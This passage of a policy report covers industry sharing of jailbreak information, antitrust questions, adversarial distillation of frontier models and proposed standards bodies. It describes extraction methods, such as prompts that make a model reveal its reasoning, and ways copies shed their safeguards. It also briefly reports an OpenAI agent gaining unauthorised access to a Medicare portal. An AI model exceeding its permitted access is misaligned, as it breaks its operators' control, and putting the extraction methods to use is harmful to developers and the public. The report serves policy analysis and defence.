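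That law's future is also uncertain. Congress had already briefly extended it when lawmakers proposed another extension early in 2026, according to FDD (2026), a Washington research institute. As of November, it was due to expire in December. A federal council also used to let infrastructure operators discuss incidents together with some legal protection, but its replacement, ANCHOR-CI, lacks that protection, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*.

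There is also no general guidance on cooperation between competitors. The two antitrust agencies withdrew theirs in December 2024, began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by July, according to aicentral's *The “Safety” Cartel*. In April 2026, the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said his team was monitoring information sharing in AI (Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026)).

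The dispute sharpened in September 2026, when Dario Amodei called for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety work. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from competition. Stanley Woodward, who now leads the antitrust division, was more open, saying the government was considering updating its 2014 guidance to cover AI, but that no developer had asked to meet him, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. By October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

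Four consumers have already sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also known as xAI) for allegedly agreeing to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that they based their complaint on the companies' public statements. The suit concerns the pace of development rather than the exchange of jailbreaks, but it shows that government guidance cannot stop private parties from suing, even if it can persuade a court.

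Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would currently challenge a proposed arrangement. Such a letter seems the best option for the Forum's channel, because it could set out what members may say about an unreleased model without allowing them to coordinate their launches.

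Antitrust law is a weak excuse for failing to share jailbreaks. The Forum's members have shared them, with their lawyers' approval, and Jonathan Kanter, who led the antitrust division under President Biden, says the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. Companies have more reason for caution when they discuss capabilities, and much more when they discuss delays.

### Secrecy and the missing figures

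The agreement's main weakness is that outsiders cannot check whether it works. The Forum has not published how many reports members have shared, how quickly they shared them or how many safeguards changed as a result. One of the six companies could be supplying nearly all the information, and warnings about a jailbreak could reach the other members within an hour or only after attackers have used it for a month.

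The Forum has a strong reason to keep the reports themselves secret. It considers some of its material too sensitive to release because people could use it to cause harm. A published jailbreak might work on models whose developers have not fixed it, and naming a suspected attacker could prompt them to change methods. Companies would also share less if every report exposed their failures to journalists or competitors.

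These reasons justify keeping the contents of reports secret, but not every figure about the channel. The Forum could publish yearly totals for each category, the typical time between discovery and sharing, and the proportion of shared jailbreaks that still worked on members' models 30 days later. An attacker could not learn a method from any of these figures. Because the Forum has only six members, some totals might reveal which company did badly that year, but the Forum could combine categories or let an independent auditor see the details and publish a summary.

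The number of reports would be the least useful of these figures. Meserole warns that important signals can get lost in a growing volume of technical information. A company could also easily raise its total by submitting 200 trivial variations of one jailbreak. The time it takes to fix a serious flaw would be harder to manipulate and closer to what users care about.

Until the Forum publishes something like this, outside tests of members' models are the closest substitute. In the Gray Swan results from November 2026, a single jailbreak attempt on chemical weapons was about four times as likely to succeed against Google DeepMind's model as against OpenAI's. Both companies belong to the Forum, so more than a year of sharing had not made their safeguards equally strong. Sharing may still have helped. The gap might have been wider without it, and the companies may have put different amounts of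 effort into fixing the weaknesses they learned about.

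## Copying of models through their outputs

Some Forum members use their private channel to detect distillation, a technique for copying a model without stealing its weights. A rival can send the model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers.

### How a student learns from a teacher

In distillation, the stronger model is the teacher and the model that trains on its answers is the student. A language model writes by giving every possible next word a probability and picking one. Suppose a teacher is completing the sentence "The loaf is dense because you used too little" and gives "yeast" a probability of 70%, "water" 20% and "flour" 10%. A company distilling its own model can read all three numbers. It trains the student to make

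−(*p*₁ log *q*₁ + *p*₂ log *q*₂ + *p*₃ log *q*₃)

as small as possible, where each *p* is the teacher's probability for a word and each *q* is the student's. The expression is smallest when the student's probabilities match the teacher's.

An outsider usually sees only the word that the teacher picked. If it was "yeast", the outsider can train the student to make −log *q*₁ small, but learns nothing about how likely the other two words were. Over many answers, though, the teacher will pick "water" about one time in five, so the outsider's average approaches the full expression. Outsiders can therefore make up for poor access by collecting many answers, which helps explain why the campaigns that American developers describe involve so many exchanges.

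Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones that cost less to run or fit on a phone. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026) calls covert or unauthorised copying adversarial distillation. Such copying often breaks the terms of use of the model being copied, known as the teacher. Copiers especially want the teacher's reasoning, the intermediate steps it writes before a final answer, which most companies don't show in full. A copier might ask for a worked solution to a hard physics problem, submit a flawed chain of reasoning for correction, or have the teacher mark another model's answer and explain the mark. Students and researchers make the same requests for innocent reasons, so a single prompt is seldom enough to identify a copier.

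### What the student does not inherit

Filters, account monitoring and customer checks are separate systems around a model, so training a student model on the model's answers does not copy them. Whoever trains the student has to build them again.

A student model trained on thousands of its teacher's refusals would learn to refuse. But someone who wants a student that codes well sends the teacher programming tasks, which it rarely refuses, and can delete any refusals before training. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such a student may have strong coding abilities but learn little or nothing of the teacher's safety training.

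The teacher's safeguards still limit what anyone can copy directly. If a classifier blocks questions about growing a dangerous virus, the student can't train on the answers. General skills are harder to protect. A model that has learned to find mistakes in ordinary programs can also look for flaws for an attacker, and scientific reasoning learned from harmless problems may carry over to weapons work.

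### The accusations of February 2026

OpenAI and Google both complained on 12 February 2026. According to Defense One (2026), OpenAI wrote to the House of Representatives committee on China about what it saw as continuing attempts by DeepSeek to distil American models. The News quotes the letter as saying that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had used outside routing services to hide where their requests came from, and that the employees had written code to collect outputs automatically.

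Google Threat Intelligence Group reported frequent extraction attempts by private companies and researchers around the world, but did not name the companies. In one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts, someone tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning by insisting that its "thinking content" be in the user's language. Google says its systems recognised the attack in real time and protected the reasoning.

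Eleven days later, Anthropic published the most detailed accusation, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), alleging that three Chinese developers had obtained more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounted for only about 1% of the total, but its prompts were well chosen. Some had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, producing grades that can guide a student model's training, and others asked it to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer.

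The accounts averaged roughly 700 exchanges each, which a busy programmer could produce, so Anthropic had to look for patterns across accounts. It found shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check whether it blamed the right companies or how it counted the exchanges. Counting them is difficult because the services that resold access to Claude mixed requests made for copying with those of unrelated customers.

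*Are China’s ‘AI tigers’ cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that CNN asked all three companies for comment and that DeepSeek had not publicly answered OpenAI's allegations. Mint's *American labs say China’s AI tigers are copycats* reports that none of the three had responded publicly, though this doesn't show whether the allegations are true.

The Forum published its brief on the same day as Anthropic's post. The brief describes methods and targets but names no company, and it warns against discouraging legitimate distillation.

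### Joint detection and the government's response

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Forum to detect copying. According to the Hindustan Times version, OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment. The companies were still sharing only limited information because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

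Pooling information can reveal copying that each company would miss on its own. Suppose a reseller opens 300 accounts with each of three developers and pays for all 900 with the same dozen bank cards. If one developer spots the pattern and shares the card details, the other two can find the other 600 accounts in an afternoon. Anthropic had already used evidence of this kind in February, when it said industry partners had seen some of the same actors on their own platforms.

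The White House promised on 23 April to tell American developers what it knew about who was copying models and how. In its memo, it blamed entities "principally based in China" but named none. The Chinese embassy called the claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. On 22 April, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill that would create a public list of those responsible and allow sanctions against them.

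On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies of model distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu). The agencies alleged that firms in China had targeted Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. China's Ministry of Commerce called the American claims "groundless and legally unsound", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI then accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation on 30 September.

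Anthropic published new figures in September as well. The daily averages in the table make the different periods easier to compare.

| Company | Exchanges Anthropic attributed to it | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | over 151 million | May to July | about 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | about 860,000 |
| Moonshot AI | over 23 million | May to July | about 250,000 |
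| Zhipu | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | about 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | about 20,000 |

DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about 80 times the one Anthropic gave in February. The figures are not enough to tell whether the copying grew or Anthropic got better at detecting it.

In October Anthropic reported that new safeguards had left copiers with 90 to 99% less data to harvest. At that rate, copiers would need 10 to 100 times as many requests to collect the same amount. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards could also block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1% of cases. For a service that handles 100 million requests a day, that could still mean up to 100,000 harmless requests blocked daily. These are early results from the company that designed the safeguards, and copiers have had little time to adapt.

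### Is copying a misuse problem?

When a company collects a million programming answers from Claude to train its own model, the immediate damage is to Anthropic's business. Google Threat Intelligence Group similarly calls copying theft of intellectual property and says it does not typically put ordinary users at risk. Copying contributes to misuse only if the new model later helps someone do harm that would otherwise have been more difficult.

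Meserole argued to Congress in June that state-linked hackers could use the improved models against the United States, and that openly released copies would let anyone misuse their abilities without worrying about safeguards. This is true only if copying made the student models considerably more capable and they are easier to misuse than their teachers.

The evidence that copying made the Chinese companies' models much more capable is incomplete. According to SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the companies' development strategy. But neither they nor Anthropic measured how much of any model's ability came from it. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, which argues for sanctions, acknowledged in the spring that the public record did not show how central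 distillation was to any particular company. A company that sent 151 million requests probably benefited from them, but it might have reached a similar level a few months later without them.

There is better evidence that some of these models are easier to misuse. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models tested. R1-0528 is now well over a year old, so the result is weak evidence about DeepSeek's current models, and it does not cover Moonshot's or MiniMax's models.

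OpenAI told Congress that safeguards often fall away when one company copies another's capabilities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Claims China's DeepSeek Distilled US Models to Gain an Edge*. A model trained from scratch also has no filters and refuses very little until its developer trains it to, so every developer has to add safeguards, whether or not it copied anything.

DeepSeek evidently knows how to restrict a model. OpenAI complained that DeepSeek's chatbot censored answers about Taiwan and Tiananmen Square. Anthropic says that DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. A developer that can train a chatbot to avoid discussing Tiananmen could put similar effort into making it refuse to help with nerve agents. According to the White House memo, as quoted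 by ASIS International, copying lets foreign companies "deliberately strip security protocols", which also describes a choice by the developer.

ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, would make a useful comparison. Stan (2026) reports in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* that the company barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models and accepted slower progress as a result. If ByteDance's models complied with harmful requests as readily as equally capable models from the accused companies, distillation could not be the main reason for the weak safeguards. On present evidence, copying probably explains some of the student models' ability, while their developers' choices explain most of the missing protection.

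Teacher models can be misused too. Toner (2026) testified to a Senate committee that leading American companies prevent misuse "with mixed success". The GTG-1002 hackers, for example, used Claude itself.

### Revenue and safety

Critics of the accusations think the American companies are mainly protecting their income. US officials estimate that unauthorised distillation costs these companies billions of dollars in profit each year, according to an anonymous source cited by Bloomberg. Many Chinese models are open-weight and cheap, which makes it harder for American developers to charge enough to pay for their data centres. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former dean of a research institute at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". A research centre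 at Fudan University attributes the campaign to American unease about Chinese progress, especially in open-source models.

The accusers' own conduct makes their complaint look worse. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* points out that many people have accused the same developers of training on other people's work without permission. Anthropic also used its findings to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, a policy that it already supported and that would hold back its competitors.

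The companies reply that the danger is real regardless of who profits from preventing it. Anthropic says that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the protections that stop people from using AI to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks, and that releasing such models openly would spread dangerous capabilities beyond any government's control. Anthropic's commercial interest in preventing distillation doesn't make these claims false.

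The companies' rules fit the commercial explanation better, however. Most leading developers of closed models ban outsiders from using distillation to build competing models, and some allow distillation for products that don't compete. A Chinese company that copied Claude and added excellent safeguards would still break Anthropic's terms, whereas a rule aimed mainly at preventing misuse would depend on the copy's safeguards. Developers could make their safety argument more convincing by publishing results from the same misuse tests for their own models, the accused companies' models and open-weight models from American firms.

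### How far open-weight models trail

Copying matters most for misuse when it helps models that anyone can download gain abilities sooner. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about four months overall. In July the AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. DeepSeek wrote that its V4 model trailed the frontier by about three to six months, according to Lawfare.

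A few months can still make a large difference. If the length of cyber task that models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, as the Institute estimated in February, a model four months behind the leader can complete tasks about 55% as long, and a model seven months behind can complete tasks about 36% as long. But open models keep improving too, so any particular ability stays exclusive to closed models only briefly. Anthropic warned in September that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 rivalled Mythos in hacking ability, less than six months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. Anthropic has an interest in giving that warning, although the timing fits the Institute's range.

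The gap may be longer than estimated. According to the White House memo, distilled models can appear to match American ones on selected benchmarks, and a student model trained on typical test problems could well do worse on unfamiliar work. Attackers also continue to use closed models even when open ones are available, which gives developers a chance to catch them.

Safeguards that only closed developers maintain mostly delay misuse. The delay helps software companies with early access to the strongest models much more than it helps small utilities or a government preparing for a new biological threat. OpenAI expects that frontier cyber capability will not stay concentrated in a few American companies for long.

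Anthropic's October figures provide a way to measure how much copying has narrowed that gap. If Chinese developers depend on distillation as heavily as the American agencies say, and other American companies can block it as well as Anthropic claims to, the gap should widen noticeably during 2027. If it stays near four months, stopping the copying will have done little to keep dangerous abilities out of models without safeguards.

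## The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Blocking copiers does not stop a rival from building a capable model by itself with few safeguards. A common safety test could help if every frontier developer had to pass it before releasing a model. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have been planning a body to set such tests. The plan began in July 2026 as a government-backed scheme that would eventually become compulsory, but by September it had reportedly become a private one.

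### From a federal plan to a private one

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published the original proposal on 14 July. A month earlier the White House had temporarily banned exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models over security concerns, and AI companies wanted a more predictable process. Hassabis proposed a body that the US government would back and the industry would mostly fund. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, independent technical experts would hold most of its board seats, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

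Developers would at first submit their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had been shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The requirement would apply to open and closed models from any country, but not to less capable systems from start-ups and universities. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the idea within about a day. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed with the direction but had argued in June for a federal agency with legal power to block unsafe models, like the one that regulates aviation.

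The White House was soon reviewing a similar plan, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy. The plan did not get past review. On 24 September, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies were going ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch their body by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, or SAFA.

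OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a self-regulatory body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The details of its name, timetable, functions and possible leaders come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, repeats the main points but notes that The Next Web had not verified them.

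The explanation for the change of plan also comes from unnamed sources. Stan writes that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. In *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of the same report, 李 adds that the process stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed new regulation. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards within the industry before the government did anything more.

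There was no public sign of a launch in early December 2026. That is consistent with the reported timetable, but Hassabis had wanted a body operating before the end of the year, which now looks unlikely.

### What the authority would do about misuse

SAFA's four main functions would reportedly be to support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their existing voluntary promises, and qualify independent auditors. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests some models, but some members of the group doubt that it has the resources to keep up, according to 李. Nobody has settled how the two bodies would divide the work.

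Testing would do the most to reduce misuse, because a common minimum standard would leave attackers with fewer poorly safeguarded models to turn to. Hassabis's version would cover cyber and biological dangers, with tests updated every quarter. Press accounts differ on whether the tests would measure resistance to jailbreaks. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action* reports that testers would check how well models withstand attempts to dodge their guardrails, which would include jailbreaks. Business Standard's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for global standards body for frontier AI* lists attempts to bypass guardrails as an "agentic" risk, which suggests that the AI system itself makes the attempt. Testing only for that risk would show little about how easily a criminal could get a model to help.

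Thirty days is enough time for benchmarks and red-team exercises but not for a laboratory trial like the one with 153 novices, which took eight weeks, not counting the analysis. People also discover jailbreaks after a model's release. Hassabis wants developers to work with the body on critical weaknesses that emerge later, and for misuse this work may matter as much as the initial test.

Common reporting rules could set a deadline for disclosing serious misuse. Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 hackers in mid-September 2025 and told the public in November. Under the current voluntary arrangements, another company could wait a year or say nothing. But the reports do not specify who would receive SAFA's incident reports, and sending them only to other developers would add little to the Frontier Model Forum's existing channel.

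Qualifying auditors is less dramatic but probably useful, since someone who is good at checking accounts may not know how to test a classifier. In October, the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, also called for certified auditors and for minimum testing standards similar to those in accounting (The Straits Times, *Minimum safety standards, independent testing are a must*).

The candidates under discussion to run SAFA reportedly included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, President Biden's science adviser. Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI, were possible scientific advisers. The working group had not yet approached everyone on the list. Christiano has rare expertise, but he also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, which would give him an obvious conflict of interest.

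### How FINRA works

Both versions of the plan are modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private, non-profit organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. Its authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, which Congress amended in 1938 to allow associations of brokers to regulate their members. FINRA was formed in 2007, when the main brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

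Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join FINRA. If a broker makes dozens of pointless trades in a pensioner's account to collect commissions, FINRA can demand the firm's records and bring a complaint before a hearing panel. The panel can fine the broker or bar him from working for any member firm. Because almost all firms are members, a bar usually ends a career in the business. The broker can appeal within FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, and finally to a federal court.

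The SEC must also approve most of FINRA's rules and can change them. Courts have treated this supervision as essential. In November 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities until the SEC had reviewed the decision, because a private body probably cannot use that much power without a government check. A private authority that could keep an AI model off the US market would face a similar objection.

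| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal, July 2026 | SAFA, as reported in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Securities Exchange Act | Government backing, legal form left open | None reported |
| Membership | Compulsory for nearly all brokerage firms | Voluntary testing, later compulsory for the US market | Undecided |
| Penalties | Fines, suspensions, bars and expulsion | Loss of the US market once testing is compulsory | Not set out |
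| Public supervisor | SEC | Federal oversight | None |
| Board | Public governors outnumber industry | Mostly independent experts | Not reported |

SAFA would therefore be funded like FINRA but lack nearly everything that makes FINRA effective. A developer that disliked a test result could apparently ignore it or leave. Leaving would also hurt the authority, because it would have so few members. If the three founders paid equal shares, one departure would remove a third of its budget, whereas losing one of FINRA's more than 3,000 member firms would barely affect it.

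Even FINRA's structure does not remove the conflict of interest in industry funding. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that pay their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. They want neutral sources to fund the writing of standards, and would let AI companies fund only shared testing equipment. Public-interest institutions would run the evaluations. Companies would have to commit to several years of access to their models, including internal ones, so that they could not withdraw it after a bad result. This is a much better design than having one industry-funded body do everything, although it still requires finding neutral funding.

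Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, argues for independent standards and auditing instead of a regulator that the White House controls. The sudden export ban in June makes the worry about political control understandable. SAFA avoids that control by having no public supervision at all, but the SEC example shows that the government can supervise by reviewing rules and hearing appeals, without letting officials decide each case as they please.

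### Opposition from Meta, Nvidia and smaller developers

Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). He is right about some dangers, since a company whose chatbot gives bad tax advice will lose customers. The argument is weaker for misuse, which can harm people who are not the developer's customers, such as the patients of a hacked hospital.

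Huang called warnings that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible" and said they were not grounded in science. Experts disagree widely about extinction, but his argument has little bearing on common tests for cyber misuse, since hackers have already used AI models against airlines and governments. Both men also have commercial reasons to oppose new controls. Nvidia sells the chips that developers use to train and run models, and Meta competes with all three of SAFA's founders.

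Smaller developers have a more serious complaint. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian company Cohere, accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but objects to who writes them. Others worry that SAFA could become a barrier to entry, especially for developers of open-weight models, who might have no say in the standards. According to 李, one person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum doubted that another organisation would solve much, and said companies and policymakers sometimes create new bodies to respond to public concern.

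Hassabis's plan exempts models below the frontier. The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"* presents this exemption as a way around the charge that large firms use regulation to hold back small ones. The plan also reserves board seats for open-source representatives. Meta and many open-weight developers would reportedly stay outside SAFA's first round of assessments, though its standards could apply to them later if their models reached the threshold. Since SAFA would also define the threshold, its founders could end up deciding when a competitor needs testing.

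Leaving open-weight models out at the start is fair to developers who had no part in writing the tests, but it is a poor way to prevent misuse. Once an open-weight model is released, its developer cannot add filters or recall copies, so it needs testing beforehand more than a closed model does.

A badly designed test could also amount to a ban on open-weight models. If it required a model to refuse 99% of jailbreak attempts with its filters running, a closed model might pass, but no open-weight model could, because users can remove the filters. A fairer test would measure how much more a malicious user could do with the model as released than with what is already available. Some open-weight models would pass because they lack dangerous abilities or add little to what existing models offer. Others would fail, and their developers could fairly complain only if the standard were stricter for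 them than for companies with closed models.

Some critics think even Hassabis's stronger version was too weak. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, quoted by thezvi in *Demis Hassabis on the New Coming Age*, complained that it had no plan for what to do once a model proved dangerous. This is a little unfair, since a model that failed would eventually lose access to the American market. But it is a good objection to the voluntary first stage, and SAFA as reported has no second stage.

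Hassabis's proposal also did not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. Threatening to exclude them from the US market would give them some reason to cooperate, but a hacker in another country could still download their models.

### How well companies kept their 2023 promises

One of SAFA's jobs would be to turn voluntary promises into practice. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on how much of that work remains. It scores the 16 companies that had signed the White House commitments of July 2023 on what they had publicly disclosed, using a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments.

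OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero, so the other five must have averaged about 54%. This commitment matters a great deal for misuse because stolen weights come without filters or monitoring.

The scores measure disclosure, so a zero does not prove that a company left its weights unprotected, and a high score is poor evidence that a company's safeguards work. But a public promise is worth little if nobody outside the company can tell whether the promise was kept. The Brennan Center ran into the same problem with the 2024 election accord.

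Wang and colleagues recommend that companies disclose how they meet their commitments in a form that others can verify. SAFA could help by replacing a vague promise to protect model weights with a list of things an auditor can check, such as how many employees can copy the weights and how quickly the company would notice a theft. It could do this without legal powers if companies let the auditors in and allowed them to publish the results, though a company that did badly would have a strong reason to refuse.

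### The White House accord

The president backed part of this work in the accord of 29 September 2026. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, the accord's promises of internal controls, outside audits and board oversight add little to what leading developers had already announced, but the companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. This could reassure them about antitrust law, although the accord is not a legal exemption. The text adds that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

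The White House met the signatories on 3 December and announced a timetable, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor and announce a process for its controls by 31 December 2026. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and each company will aim to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

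The accord covers cyber, biological and chemical risks, but the controls described in December are meant to stop models from accessing computer systems "in unexpected ways". These controls are a sensible response to OpenAI's runaway agents, though they would do much less to stop a criminal from using a model to break into an airline's systems, since the model would be behaving as its user expected. Unless the internal standards also cover jailbreaks, account monitoring and access to the strongest models, a company could meet every deadline without making its products any harder to misuse.

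Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, and there is no published penalty for missing a date. Amazon and Microsoft, which belong to the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign the accord. Still, unlike SAFA as it stands, the accord already exists and includes Meta and Nvidia.

### What binding rules add

The Straits Times reports that more than 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in September calling for binding government oversight of frontier models to replace corporate self-regulation. The EU already has such oversight under its AI Act, which requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them against attack, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and order a developer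 to reduce a risk or withdraw the model. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Even a fine that large may not deter every company. If a company thought it had a 20% chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most 0.6% of a year's turnover, or about two days of revenue. A company that gained more than that by skipping a test would profit on average. The threat of having to withdraw a model from the whole European market is therefore probably the stronger deterrent.

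The European rules address misuse more directly than the accord, because the code of practice lists cyber offence, CBRN weapons and manipulation as risks. The rules also cover open-weight models that pose systemic risk. Meta declined to sign the code but must still obey the Act. One weakness is that models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

Illinois has taken a narrower approach with a law on audits. An audit could catch a company that promises to monitor accounts for weapons requests but doesn't, provided the auditor checks the monitoring and not just the paperwork. But if the auditor only checks whether a company follows its own framework, a company with a weak framework will pass easily. The Illinois approach therefore needs good standards, which SAFA might supply.

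Australia published its plan on 10 November 2026, seven weeks after its prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a Medicare statistics portal. The plan places no duties on developers until the government turns it into rules. As far as anyone has said, the Medicare incident was a failure of control rather than misuse, so rules designed mainly to prevent a repeat might not cover hackers who deliberately use agents.

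California's newest proposals have a similar emphasis. A report commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom and released on 18 November recommends independent monitors inside AI companies, emergency shutdown orders, and state power to limit AI systems that improve themselves. Hashim, Irwin and Ford write in *Policy can still work on short timelines* (2026) that the incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, plans to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January. Monitors could help prevent misuse if they were allowed to check safeguards as well as training. A shutdown order could cut off criminals' access to a hosted model within hours, but it could not stop them from using a model they had already downloaded.

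A revised federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national minimum for AI rules. Hashim and colleagues think the prospects for federal legislation look poor if there are only a few months to act, though they do not rule it out.

Meanwhile, companies continue to make voluntary commitments. In November 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Cohere were among ten developers that joined six governments in the Paris call for AI safety and security. They agreed to allow some independent testing, follow common technical standards and shut systems down when things go wrong. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* reports that Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments had not signed, and that nobody had explained how the commitments would be enforced. Two months after Gomez complained of a cartel, Cohere, his company, accepted common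 standards alongside two of the firms he had in mind. This supports his claim that he objected to who was writing the rules, not to having rules.

SAFA's founders could act on that objection without giving up much. They could give Cohere, Mistral and other open-weight developers a vote on the tests before setting the threshold, and let someone outside the industry pay for writing the tests. Governments could then adopt the tests without asking auditors to check companies against rules that three of those companies had paid for.
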